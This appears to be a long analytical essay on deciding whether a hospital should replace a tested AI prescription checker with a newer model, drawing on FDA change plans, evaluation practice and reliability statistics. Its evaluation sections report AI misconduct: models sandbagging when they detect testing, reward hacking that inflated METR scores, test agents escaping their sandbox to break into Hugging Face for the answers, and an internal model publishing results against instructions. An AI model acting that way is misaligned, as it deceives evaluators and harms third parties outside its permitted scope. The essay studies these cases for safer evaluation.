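If the hospital keeps a fixed version of a model so that its test record stays valid, it also keeps that version's weaknesses, including any that people have learned to exploit. OpenAI's addendum reports how often two versions of GPT-5 produced disallowed content when testers inserted known jailbreaks into requests for forbidden material. On prompts about non-violent crime, the rate was 7.4% for the August version and 4.3% for the October version. On prompts about violence, it fell from 5.8% to 3.2%. An organisation that had approved and stayed with the August version would have kept the higher rates, while attackers had more time to study that version.

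Some fixes are part of the service around a model. OpenAI describes a safeguard that helps ChatGPT recognise harmful intent that emerges over several conversations. An organisation that connects an old model to its own software might have to build a similar safeguard.

An update can also make a model worse at something else. The October version did slightly worse than the August one on extremist content (92.5% of responses passed, down from 93.3%), and its rate of false answers on a factual quiz rose from 49% to 52%. A hospital that accepted an update to fix a jailbreak would still need to check that the new version hadn't become worse at catching overdoses.

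### The Pentagon's 30-day target

The American military has made it policy to prefer new models. In a January 9, 2026 memorandum on the Department of War's AI strategy, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed officials to arrange for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models (Department of War, 2026).

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race in which "speed wins". He writes that models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day", and that the department can't rely on ones that are months or years old. He concludes that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't behave as people intend. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes a similar complaint from Under Secretary Emil Michael, who said the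 department had never used AI to its full potential.

Hegseth believes the benefits forgone in the formula are very large, because a rival may gain an advantage during any delay. He also expects the military to learn by giving operators AI and gathering feedback within days. He lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

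The memorandum also requires AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". Defense One (2026) explains that AI then has to meet only the legal standard for force in general, not a higher one specific to AI. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth defined responsible AI as truthful systems that the department uses securely and within the law. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* treats the drive for rapid adoption as a change in who holds decision-making authority.

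The memorandum doesn't estimate either of the risks it compares. It also sets the same deadline for very different uses, from general AI tools for three million staff to agents that help plan and carry out attacks. A mistake in choosing a target is far more serious than a mistake in a travel form, so a delay that is wasteful for travel forms could be worthwhile for targeting.

Thirty days contain about 21 working days, barely more than the 20 that the European code of practice treats as a minimum for most evaluations. That leaves almost no time to fix anything the evaluators find. The hospital's pharmacists could mark about 210 cases in that time, and even if B missed none of them, the upper bound on its miss rate would still be 1.4%. No rival gains from the hospital's delay, so the hospital also has less reason to accept such a deadline.

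### Karnofsky's argument for starting early

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues for developing safety practices quickly. Nuclear regulators can quantify risks because they concentrate on a limited set of accidents that could damage the reactor core. Drug regulators generally look at effects on health measures chosen in advance. AI could cause many more kinds of harm, some of them still speculative, and Karnofsky thinks a mature understanding of them could easily take decades. Some of the evidence may not be available until dangerous systems have been built.

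Karnofsky wants companies to adopt imperfect safety practices early and keep revising them, much as software firms release a basic product and improve it. His main example is the *if-then commitment*, in which a company promises to apply certain protections if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. Google DeepMind described its version, released in 2024, as exploratory. Karnofsky accepts that such practices will often lack a proper justification. He suggests that critics look instead at how often companies revise their practices and whether they resolve the questions they have left open.

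This argument for B is weaker than it may appear. A company that finds a gap in a draft safety policy can rewrite the policy, often before the gap has hurt anyone. But if the hospital relies on B's failures to show what needs fixing, patients suffer those failures first. If B has a fault that kills a patient once in every 5,000 dangerous prescriptions, the hospital should expect about one death a year from it.

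Early release can save lives even when failures are fatal. In RAND's model, releasing driverless cars early saves lives overall, even after counting deaths in those cars, because each crash kills a few people while safer driving saves many more over time. That reasoning fails if a single error could outweigh all the benefits, or if the same fault could strike everywhere at once before anyone could correct it. One of Karnofsky's examples is AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons. He wants protections in place early, even if they are imperfect, because waiting for perfect ones could leave people exposed for years. That argument does not justify releasing a dangerous model to see what happens.

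The hospital could follow his advice by drafting rules for monitoring B this week and revising them every month. His argument is not a reason to let B check prescriptions unsupervised while the hospital works out the rules.

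## The case for investing in evaluation before either model

The cases for A and for B both rest on the assumption that a hospital learns about a new model slowly. The pharmacists need about three months to test B enough to match A's upper bound, and they will have to start again when Model C comes out. Some people would speed up testing first. They think the hospital's ability to test models matters more for safety than any model, because that ability will remain after the hospital stops using both A and B.

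### Tests outlast models

Developers now replace their models within months, and a test result applies only to the version tested. But evaluators can reuse a stored prescription with an agreed right answer to test any model that can read it.

This may be why the hospital knows so little about B. Suppose the pharmacists tested A on live orders and kept its results, along with the six orders it missed, but didn't save the other 2,994 in a form another model could read. If they had saved all 3,000, with the patients' notes and the right answers, they could have run B on them in a day. If B had missed none, the upper bound on its miss rate would now be 0.1% instead of 2.95%.

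Building a reusable suite costs more at first. Say the pharmacists take 300 working days to prepare 3,000 cases, as before, and a programmer takes 60 more to write software that runs a model on them and marks its answers. Each model then takes 20 days, which the pharmacists spend reading its misses and checking a sample of the automatic marks. If they threw the cases away each time, every model would take 300 days. For n models, the totals are:

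reusable suite: 360 + 20n days

testing from scratch: 300n days

Testing one model takes 380 days with the suite and 300 without it. Testing two takes 400 days with the suite and 600 without it, and testing five takes 460 with it and 1,500 without it. In general, the suite saves time once the number of models is greater than F/(s − r), where F is the number of days needed to build the suite, s is the number needed to test one model from scratch, and r is the number needed to run the suite for each model. Here that is 360/280, or about 1.3, so the hospital saves time from the second model on.

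The shorter wait may matter more than the saved labour. With the suite in place, the hospital could keep using A when Model C came out, test C for four weeks, and switch if C did better. Each time a new model came out, the hospital would face the choice between an old model and an untested one for only a month.

The hospital would need more than 16 months to build the full suite, and A would miss about 14 dangerous prescriptions in that time. But the pharmacists already have to spend three months preparing 660 more cases to bring B up to A's bound. If they save those cases, they will have a modest suite to start with at the end of the three months.

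### What the hospital would build

The stored cases need to include safe prescriptions too, so that the hospital can measure false alarms. The hospital also needs a simulator, such as a copy of its records system with invented patients, because stored cases can't cover every hazard. It can use the simulator to see what a model does when the drug database goes offline or when a doctor argues with an alert.

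The grading software marks each answer right or wrong, so a mistake in it distorts the score of every model the hospital tests. If two pharmacists disagree about whether a dose is dangerous, someone has to settle the disagreement before the software can mark answers about that dose.

Monitoring is difficult because A's misses are rare. If one prescription in 100 is dangerous, the hospital handles about 500,000 prescriptions a year, and A misses 10 of the dangerous ones. Pharmacists who re-read a random 2% of the orders that raised no alert would read nearly 10,000 a year and find one of A's misses about every five years. They would do better to look for signs of harm, such as patients needing an antidote soon after starting a new drug.

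Each incident the pharmacists find can become a test. Suppose a nurse enters a child's weight in pounds, A reads it as kilograms, and the child gets about twice the right dose. The pharmacists can add that order and a dozen variations to the suite, and every later model will have to handle these cases before it reaches a ward. They should keep the incident cases separate from the rest of the suite. A failed on them by definition, so a suite full of them would make B look better even if B made just as many mistakes elsewhere. The pharmacists can use the incident cases to check whether an old failure has come back, but they need a representative sample of prescriptions to estimate the miss rate.

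### Approving the test in advance

The FDA already approves the tests for some medical software changes before the changes are made. Normally, a manufacturer has to apply again before it makes a significant change to an AI medical device. But under a *predetermined change control plan*, the FDA reviews the intended changes and the method of testing them when it authorises the device. If one of those changes then passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without applying again.

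The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, which the 2025 edition keeps. The manufacturer first states which specific changes it intends to make, how often it will make them, and whether every site will get the same ones. It then writes a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result, and releasing and monitoring the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

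The protocol must set the pass marks in advance. The FDA wants the protocol to state that if a change misses its pass mark, the manufacturer will record the failure and won't release the change. The manufacturer may test again only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. The manufacturer must also compare each new version with the original device as well as with the latest one. If each version were compared only with the one before and allowed to be 2 points less sensitive, five updates could lower sensitivity by 10 points without any of them failing.

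The FDA's invented examples show the limits of what a plan covers. In one, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms, as its plan allows. If the new version gives fewer false alarms and detects about as many emergencies, the manufacturer can release it. But if the new version also predicts emergencies before they begin, the manufacturer must submit a new application before advertising that ability, because the plan contained no method of testing predictions. In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings carries out a planned change but has to judge the results against a different standard from the one in its protocol. The maker also needs a new application, even though the FDA had approved the change itself.

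*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports an update made under such a plan. Fibresolve reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 1 identified 34 of the 83 (41.0%) and version 2 identified 37 (44.6%).

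Three extra patients could easily be luck, and the researchers don't claim a proven improvement. They had to rule out a drop of 10 percentage points or more with version 2, and they did. The 95% interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, a width of about 10 points. Keeping a fixed test set makes this interval narrower. If the researchers had tested the versions on two separate groups of 83 patients, it would have been about 30 points wide, because one group might have had harder cases.

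Among the same patients, the update didn't improve detection in those whose lung capacity was still close to normal, and both versions found only 11.8% of cases in that group. A 10-point margin is also generous for a device that initially found 41% of cases, since a version that found only 32% could pass in a large enough study. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

Few manufacturers use these plans. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. This may be partly because the final guidance only came out in December 2024. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar exception for changes that a provider defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law doesn't specify how much detail the provider must give.

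A manufacturer's plan covers changes to its own device, so it wouldn't authorise the hospital to replace A with another company's model. But the hospital can copy the method. Before anyone has seen B's results, it can write down which prescriptions a new model will check, which cases the model will be tested on, and how many misses and false alarms the hospital will accept.

### What outside testers should report

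A hospital that can't build all of this may rely partly on outside testers, and must then know what their results mean. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) stresses that a score depends on how much computing the testers allow and on the *harness*, which is the prompts, tools, memory and retry rules they put around a model. When the UK's AI Security Institute let models use ten times as much text in a hacking exercise, their performance rose by up to 59% and was still rising at the limit. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as the result for that harness and computing budget, since the model might do better with a larger one.

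OpenAI wants testers to state which claim they are testing. To learn the most a model can do, they should give it the strongest realistic harness. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test safeguards, they should attack as hard as a real adversary would. The hospital needs to compare the two models, and it can't do that using a vendor's report on how well B did with a harness built specially for it.

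Testers should also report how they checked for misleading results. A model may have seen the answers in training, refused some tasks, or deliberately underperformed because it detected that it was being tested. Some tasks may be impossible or graded incorrectly. A model may also find a shortcut that earns credit without doing the work, which researchers call *reward hacking*. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model is expected to complete half the time. It first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after its staff read the results and discounted the successes that came from reward hacking.

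OpenAI also uses METR as its example of how to change a test while keeping models comparable. When METR added tasks and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and retested models on the new setup. The hospital would likewise have to retest A whenever it changed its test suite substantially, which is a reason to keep access to A after switching.

These recommendations come from OpenAI, which is advising others on how to test its own models. It asks outside testers to run the models at least once through Codex, its coding agent, because customers are likely to use them that way. In a test for dangerous abilities, a stronger harness makes OpenAI's model look more dangerous, so this advice works against the company's interests. But OpenAI also suggests Codex as a common harness for comparing coding models from different companies, and Codex may suit OpenAI's models better than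 a rival's. The recommendations leave open how to test for misaligned behaviour.

They also give little information about the organisation that uses the model. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, distinguish an audit, which looks mainly at a system's results after release, from *assurance*, which also examines how people plan, build and run it. They argue that assurance should cover both process and results, involve everyone from managers to the people the system affects, give assessors clear instructions, end in concrete recommendations, and rest on evidence that the method works. At the hospital, an assessor would interview nurses as well as run prescriptions through the model, and might learn that the night shift ignores the alerts, which no stored case would show.

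Kim and colleagues wrote interview questions, a scoring guide and a report template, and tried them on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. They also interviewed six experts. The early results were encouraging, but Kim and colleagues say the method needs larger and longer studies. They don't try to prove that a better process leads to a better system.

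### Tests lose value as models improve

The argument that evaluation is an asset depends on tests outlasting models, and some of the best-known tests haven't lasted long. By May 2026, METR had estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it couldn't tell how far past that point the model was.

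Tests can also turn out to have been faulty for years. Developers used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, to compare coding models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The failures were therefore partly due to faults in the benchmark rather than a lack of ability. OpenAI had picked problems where faults were likely, so the share of faulty problems across all 500 may be much lower.

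Supporters of the asset argument can reply that the hospital is asking an easier question than METR. METR wants to know how far ability has advanced, so it needs harder tasks whenever models master the old ones, while the hospital only needs a model for one job. If B and C both catch all 3,000 dangerous prescriptions, the suite shows with 95% confidence that each misses no more than about 0.1% of cases like these. That may be all the hospital needs to know, even though the suite can't show which model is better.

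The hospital's cases will also become less useful for other reasons. Doctors start using new drugs, and a dose that was standard when the pharmacists wrote a case may later be considered dangerous. If the hospital sends its cases to a vendor's servers, the vendor might train the next model on them, so the contract should forbid such training. Reuse also lets the people who tune prompts gradually learn the cases kept for the final score. The FDA asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this.

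Replacing old cases adds to the work of testing each new model. If the pharmacists replaced a fifth of the suite each time, that would add 60 days, for a total of 80, and the suite would still save time overall by the second model. If they had to replace all 3,000 cases each time, the total would be 320 days per model, more than testing from scratch, and the suite would never save time. The case for treating the suite as an asset therefore holds only if most of the cases can be reused from one model to the next. Reuse is more plausible for cases about penicillin allergies than for the hardest programming problems.

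### When the test does the harm

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack with their safeguards removed. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and had no part in the test. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reported that Hugging Face's site held the answers to the test. After investigating, METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined the attack, apparently more to find out how the scoring worked than to steal the answers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the incident to an aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who weren't aboard.

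*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) explains why testing can be riskier than ordinary use. Testers often switch off safeguards to see behaviour that the safeguards would hide. They also give an agent a goal and let it keep trying. Unlike ordinary software, the agent can plan a new approach during the test when one fails, and the easiest way to succeed may turn out to be a route out of the test environment.

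Lu recommends relaxing safeguards only inside an outer barrier that stays in force whatever happens within it. Testers can let a misbehaving agent continue inside the barrier to learn from it, but they have to stop the test if the barrier is at risk or they can no longer follow what the agent is doing. After stopping the agent, someone has to check separately that everything else has stopped, because the agent may have started other programs or passed work to other agents. Even a complete shutdown can't undo damage to another organisation's systems.

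The hospital's tests are much less dangerous, since a model that reads stored prescriptions and returns a yes or no has little opportunity to do harm. The simulator needs more care, because an invented overdose could reach a real patient if someone connects it to the real pharmacy by mistake.

Lu thinks the safety measures themselves should be reusable. Once one team has thoroughly checked a test environment, others could rely on that work and examine only what differs in their own case. Teams would then share the work of safe testing, as a suite lets them share the work of writing cases. But nobody has established which of those checks carry over to a new setting, and a flaw in a shared environment would expose every team that used it.

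### Who can act on a bad result

An excellent test suite protects nobody if a hospital learns from it that B misses 3% of dangerous prescriptions but deploys B anyway because it has already signed the contract.

Public rules often have this gap. Transformer reported that in July 2026 California's was the only American state law on advanced AI in force. It requires the largest developers to report regularly on the risks of models they use internally. A single adviser reviews the reports, and the state can't order a company to change anything. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but the auditors will check only whether a company follows its own safety plan, not whether the plan is any good.

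Companies sometimes pause use of a model voluntarily. One of OpenAI's internal models posted its test results on a public website despite an instruction to keep them private. OpenAI withdrew the model and improved its safeguards before returning it to internal use. No law required this, and outsiders couldn't have insisted on it because OpenAI apparently didn't disclose the incident for at least ten weeks.

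The FDA's plans come closer to attaching consequences to a bad result. A manufacturer that departs from its plan is generally selling the device illegally, and the FDA can seize the device or seek a court order. The hospital can attach consequences without a regulator because it decides what to deploy. It can name the person who may refuse a model, give that person the pass marks before testing starts, and make any contract with B's vendor conditional on B passing.

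The hospital also needs something to use if B fails. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. If A's vendor did the same while B was failing its tests, a firm rule against deploying B would leave the pharmacists to check nearly 1,400 prescriptions a day by hand. Before relying on its ability to reject a model, the hospital should find out how long A's vendor will keep A available and how many prescriptions the pharmacists could check without A.

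## Whether test results carry over to a new version or setting

So far, A's 3,000 cases have counted as evidence only about A, not B. That may be too strict if, for example, B is A's successor from the same vendor and will do the same job on the same wards. A's record then seems to be evidence about B too, and if it is, B needs fewer tests of its own. The same question arises when the hospital moves A to a new setting, such as a children's ward.

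### What "proven in use" demands

IEC 61508, the main international safety standard for electronic and programmable systems, lets engineers cite a component's service history as evidence that it is safe. This *proven in use* argument appeals to people who are replacing old equipment or can't find a device assessed under the standard. But The 61508 Association's *Proven in Use* (2023) describes the requirements as very demanding. The user keeps overall responsibility even when a supplier does the assessment, and must have a formal system for gathering reliability data.

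The history also has to come from an identical system under identical conditions of use, as Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*. By that rule, the hospital can't use A's record to assess B. Salako and colleagues find this too strict. A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so they think the old record is still relevant but weaker evidence, although it is hard to work out how much weaker.

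Engineers may use a 2016 supplement to the standard to claim that existing software is proven in use for safety integrity levels 1 and 2, the two least strict (Standards Australia, *IEC TS 61508-3-1:2016*, 2016). The old and new hardware, compiler settings, configuration and interfaces should match closely, and engineers should analyse and document any differences (summary in iTeh Standards, *IEC TS 61508-3-1:2016*, 2016). For the hospital, the equivalents would be the provider that runs the model, the numerical precision, the prompt and the connection to the drug database. A new edition of the standard is due in early 2027, and its main changes include a revised annex on proven in use (Genorma, *IEC 61508-7 ED3*).

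### No worse than the existing system

Some regulators require only that a new system be at least as good as the old one. The FDA clears many medical devices as "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, and French railway law requires that a change leave the system at least as safe as before. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, call this principle *no worse than the existing system* and examine how much an assessor gains from believing that a new system satisfies it.

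Test results from an old system provide very little assurance about a new one that hasn't been tested. Suppose an assessor knows that the old system fails once in 1,000 uses and is 90% sure that the new one is no worse. If the new one is worse, it could fail every time, so the worst-case expected failure rate is just over 10%.

A few tests rule out anything that bad. In another of their examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 uses and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The worst-case expected failure rate starts at 11%, drops to 0.5% after ten clean tests of the new system, and reaches 0.104% after 1,000 clean tests. It never goes below 0.1%, because the assessor has given no reason to think either system is better than that.

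Littlewood and colleagues also warn against taking beliefs about A's failure rate as the starting beliefs about B and updating them with B's tests, even if the pharmacists are certain that B is no worse than A. This method is too optimistic, though it looks cautious. If A is bad, B could be better than A and still be mediocre, and a mediocre model is more likely than a bad one to pass the tests. In one example, the old system's expected failure rate is about 0.1% and the new one passes 10,000 tests. The method gives the new system an expected failure rate of about 0.008%, but it could be as high as 0.014%.

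### The two-version theorem

Zhao and colleagues extended their method for a single system to cover an old version A and a new version B. The assessor states two beliefs:

- θ is the probability that A meets its design goal, a failure rate of at most ε.
- φ is the probability that B's failure rate is no higher than A's.

Suppose A has then passed m tests without a failure and B has passed n, and the assessor wants to show that B's failure rate is no higher than p. Many combinations of failure rates for A and B fit the two beliefs. The least favourable starting point puts all of the probability on three of them:

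- A and B both only just meet the design goal, with probability φ + θ − 1.
- A and B are both slightly worse than p, with probability 1 − θ.
- A is practically perfect and B is slightly worse than p, with probability 1 − φ.

Weighting each combination by its chance of producing the two clean records gives the assessor's confidence in B:

(φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)ᵐ⁺ⁿ / [(φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)ᵐ⁺ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ᵐ⁺ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

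(The full formula includes a lowest achievable failure rate for A, which is small enough to treat as zero here.) The last term in the denominator does not contain m because a practically perfect A would pass any number of tests. Only tests of B, therefore, can rule out the third combination. If φ is no greater than 1 − θ, the first combination has zero probability, and the method gives no confidence in B.

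Zhao and colleagues applied this to their self-driving car. Suppose an assessor starts out 90% confident that version A meets its design goal, and A then drives the 69 million fatality-free miles it needs to show that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The company then releases version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, A's miles count in full and B needs no more. If the assessor is 99% sure, B needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80%, Zhao and colleagues say B needs around 170 million (their formula gives 177 million), more than twice what A needed.

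Zhao and colleagues explain that B needs more miles than A, even though A has done well, because the assessor holds a weaker belief about B. The assessor began with 90% confidence that A met a very strict goal, but believes only that B is probably no worse than A. They think it may be unwise to discard what the assessor knows about A, but suggest also working out how many miles B would need if assessed from scratch.

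### The same calculation for the hospital

The theorem requires a clean record, and A missed six dangerous prescriptions. But suppose that none of the six could have killed a patient. A then has 3,000 clean cases if the hospital counts only potentially fatal misses. The pharmacists want 95% confidence that B's rate of such misses is at most 1 in 1,000. The design goal is 1 in 10,000, and they are 90% sure that A meets it. The formula then gives these results:

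| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Clean cases B needs if A has no record | Clean cases B needs after A's 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 950 | 0 |
| 95% | 1,340 | 560 |
| 80% | 2,330 | 2,240 |

At 99%, A's record is enough on its own. At 80%, A's 3,000 cases, which took the pharmacists over a year to mark, reduce the number of cases needed to test B by only about 90, because the main doubt is then whether B is worse than A, and more evidence about A can't resolve that.

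If the pharmacists ignored A's record and were 90% sure that B met the design goal, B would need about 830 clean cases. Relying on A's record reduces the testing only if they are more than about 94% sure that B is no worse than A. B has already passed 100 cases, so at ten a day the remaining tests would take 46 working days if they were 95% sure that B is no worse, 214 if they were 80% sure, and 73 if they ignored A's record.

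The comparison with 830 isn't quite fair, because that figure assumes a belief about B that the table doesn't. Salako and colleagues worked out what happens when the assessor holds the 90% belief about both versions. By their formulas, B would need about 510 cases instead of 560 when the pharmacists are 95% sure that it is no worse than A, and about 1,290 instead of 2,240 when they are 80% sure. The 1,290 is still more than 830, even though the pharmacists now have A's record as well as the belief about B. Most of the difference arises because, in the least favourable starting point, B is too dangerous only when A is practically perfect, and A's clean record makes that combination more likely. The record also rules out a less likely possibility, that A is terrible and B is good, which slightly lowers confidence in B.

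### Why a longer record for A can count against B

If the pharmacists are 80% sure that B is no worse than A, B needs the fewest clean cases of its own, 2,160, when A has passed about 1,500. B needs 2,240 when A has passed 3,000, and about 5,200 when A has passed 30,000. Even if the pharmacists are 99% sure, B again needs tests of its own once A has passed more than about 15,400 cases.

Each case that A handles without failure is slightly stronger evidence that A is practically perfect than that it only just meets its design goal. But the least favourable starting assumptions pair a practically perfect A with a B that is slightly too dangerous, so that combination gets more weight as A's clean record grows. A also becomes harder for B to match. B could be worse than a nearly perfect A and still be very good, but the method assumes that B would then fall just short of what the hospital requires.

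Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to this assumption because experience rarely supports it, but nothing the assessor has said excludes it. They recommend rechecking the beliefs after such a result, since the assessor may have left out something the evidence supports or recorded it wrongly. For example, if A and B share most of their design, a very good A might make a very good B more likely, and the pharmacists could add that claim if they can support it. They also tried a stronger belief, that B is equally likely to be no worse than A whether A is good or bad. This often helped, but an extremely long record for A still eventually counted against B. They warn that picking whichever belief gives the most favourable answer would be unethical and dangerous.

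### Where confidence in B could come from

So the result depends mostly on φ, and the hospital needs a reason for the value it chooses. Salako and colleagues describe several kinds of change that might justify a particular value.

Carrying over test results is best justified when the change only adds a separate safety check. Suppose the hospital keeps A, adds the program with fixed dose limits, and raises an alert whenever either of them does. Any order that gets past the pair has also got past A, so the pair can't miss more dangerous orders than A alone. The hospital could be very confident that the new arrangement is no worse at catching them, with a little doubt because the two might be connected incorrectly. It would have to check false alarms separately, because adding the program can increase their number but can't reduce it.

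Repairing a known fault gives a weaker reason, since repairs sometimes introduce new faults. Here φ should reflect how often repairs to similar systems have made them worse.

The fact that a new system was built with better methods is weaker evidence still. People may reasonably expect a better method to produce better systems on average, but B could be an unusually poor product of a good method, or A an unusually good product of a worse one. This is the hospital's situation if B is a newly trained model. The hospital may be in the same situation even with an update that the vendor calls a fix, because further training can change a model's answers to prescriptions unrelated to the fault.

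The vendor's history gives a rough estimate of the chance that its next update will be no worse than the version it replaces. If the last five updates were all no worse, that chance is 6/7, or 86%, by the rule Littlewood and Strigini used for a developer's past successes. B would then need about 1,790 clean cases. The vendor would need 18 such updates in a row to justify 95%, and 98 to justify 99%. Someone must also have established that each update was no worse at checking prescriptions, which a higher benchmark score doesn't show.

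### Updates that make some things worse

A record of steady improvement doesn't show that the latest update is an improvement. Zhao and colleagues make this point about statistical models that predict a car's future failures from its past ones. Such a model may forecast well for years, but if the newest update makes the car far more dangerous, the forecast won't change until the car fails sooner than predicted. Until then, it understates the danger of the version on the road.

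Updates to language models often improve one kind of behaviour and damage another. The October 2025 update to GPT-5, for example, resisted jailbreaks better but gave more false answers on a factual quiz, and GPT-5-mini had mixed results against GPT-4o. These comparisons are too few, and too far from pharmacy work, to give the hospital a value for φ, but they do show that "no worse" has to refer to a particular kind of failure. If the pharmacists were 95% sure that B was no worse at each of four tasks, and the four were independent, they would be only 81% sure that it was no worse at all of them.

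An average score can also hide new mistakes. Suppose B runs on A's 3,000 cases and misses 4, while A missed 6. B's score is better, but its 4 misses might all be prescriptions that A caught.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, showed that updating to a more accurate model can make a person and the model perform worse as a team. Users learn where a model tends to go wrong and check it there, but an update can introduce errors where they have learned to trust it. Bansal and colleagues measure an update's *compatibility* as the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right. In the hospital's example, B gets 2,990 of A's 2,994 correct cases right, so its compatibility is 99.87%.

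Even with a figure that high, more of B's mistakes than A's could reach patients, although B made fewer. Three of A's six misses involved children. Suppose the pharmacists have learned to re-read every child's prescription and catch those three, so only the other three reach patients. If B's four misses all involve adults, nobody re-reads those prescriptions and all four reach patients.

The hospital can find such cases before switching by running both models on A's test prescriptions, if it has kept them. It should look at each prescription on which the answers differ, then change what the pharmacists re-read. Bansal and colleagues also proposed that developers penalise a new version during training for errors on cases that the old version got right.

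### The same model in a new setting

If the hospital moves A to another ward, the model stays the same but the mix of prescriptions changes. A misses dangerous prescriptions for children more often than those for adults, so its overall miss rate should fall from 0.2% to about 0.14% in a clinic where only one dangerous prescription in 50 is for a child. On a children's ward, the rate would be about 2%, but it could be as high as 5%, because A's record includes only 150 children.

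Salako and colleagues apply the same reasoning to stress tests. If a tester deliberately includes a larger share of hard cases than the system will meet in use, the test should overstate the failure rate. The argument holds only if the miss rate for each kind of case stays the same in the new setting and the tester knows which kinds are hard.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, estimate how much old evidence is worth when the assumptions needed to reuse it are only probably true. In their August 2026 example, a self-driving car has operated in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer. Difficult scenarios, such as heavy traffic in rain, make up 14% of scenarios in winter and 9% in summer. An assessor is 90% sure the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter, and 80% sure it meets a goal of one failure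 in 10,000 scenarios in each season. The assessor wants to show that it fails no more than once in 1,000 scenarios in summer.

They found that 1,000 clean winter scenarios could replace about 120 summer ones. For an assessor with 200 clean summer scenarios, the winter record raised confidence from 84% to about 90%, and further winter driving added little. They left out the proof, and their figures don't match the formula that Salako and colleagues published in 2021 for the same beliefs. That formula gives about 85% confidence with the winter record and lets it replace about 160 summer scenarios. By either calculation, the assessor needs six to eight winter scenarios to replace one summer scenario, even though the car and the streets are the same.

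Reusing old evidence also depends on how failures were recorded. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records of when a system failed but not how. For a car's safety monitor, such a record doesn't distinguish braking for no reason from failing to brake in an emergency. They found that claims based on these records can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A hospital log of "12 errors" has the same defect if nobody noted which were missed overdoses and which were false alarms.

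Correct alerts are hard to record too. If A raises an alert and the doctor changes the order, the patient never takes the original dose, so a good outcome doesn't show that the alert was necessary. A pharmacist has to judge the original order separately, using the patient's notes from that moment, so the log should keep those notes along with the model version and the ward.

### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on June 4, 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reports that about 40 seconds into the flight sequence, at a height of about 3,700 metres, the rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded. According to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), it behaved normally for 36 seconds, until both of its inertial reference systems, which track its position and motion, failed at the same time.

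The units contained software from the earlier Ariane 4. According to BTW Media's account of the inquiry's findings, one function tried to store a number related to the rocket's horizontal motion in a space that could hold nothing above 32,767. The number was too large, and nobody had protected that step against an error. Each unit then shut itself down, as its specification required. The backup ran the same software on the same flight, so it failed for the same reason.

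Ariane 5 didn't need the function after lift-off. Engineers had kept it running because Ariane 4 required it, and they had left Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification. The full-system tests didn't expose the problem because they used simulated outputs instead of the real units. Littlewood and colleagues cite the loss as a famous case of a mistaken belief that a new environment was no harder on a component than the old one. In the theorem's terms, that belief amounted to setting φ close to 1 without checking the condition that mattered.

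A commentary from the University of Bielefeld argues that an overlooked requirement, not reuse, caused the failure, and that newly written software could have failed in the same way. That is a fair point about where the mistake began. But the software's good record on Ariane 4 didn't show how it would handle values that Ariane 4 had never produced, and ten more years of successful flights wouldn't have shown this either.

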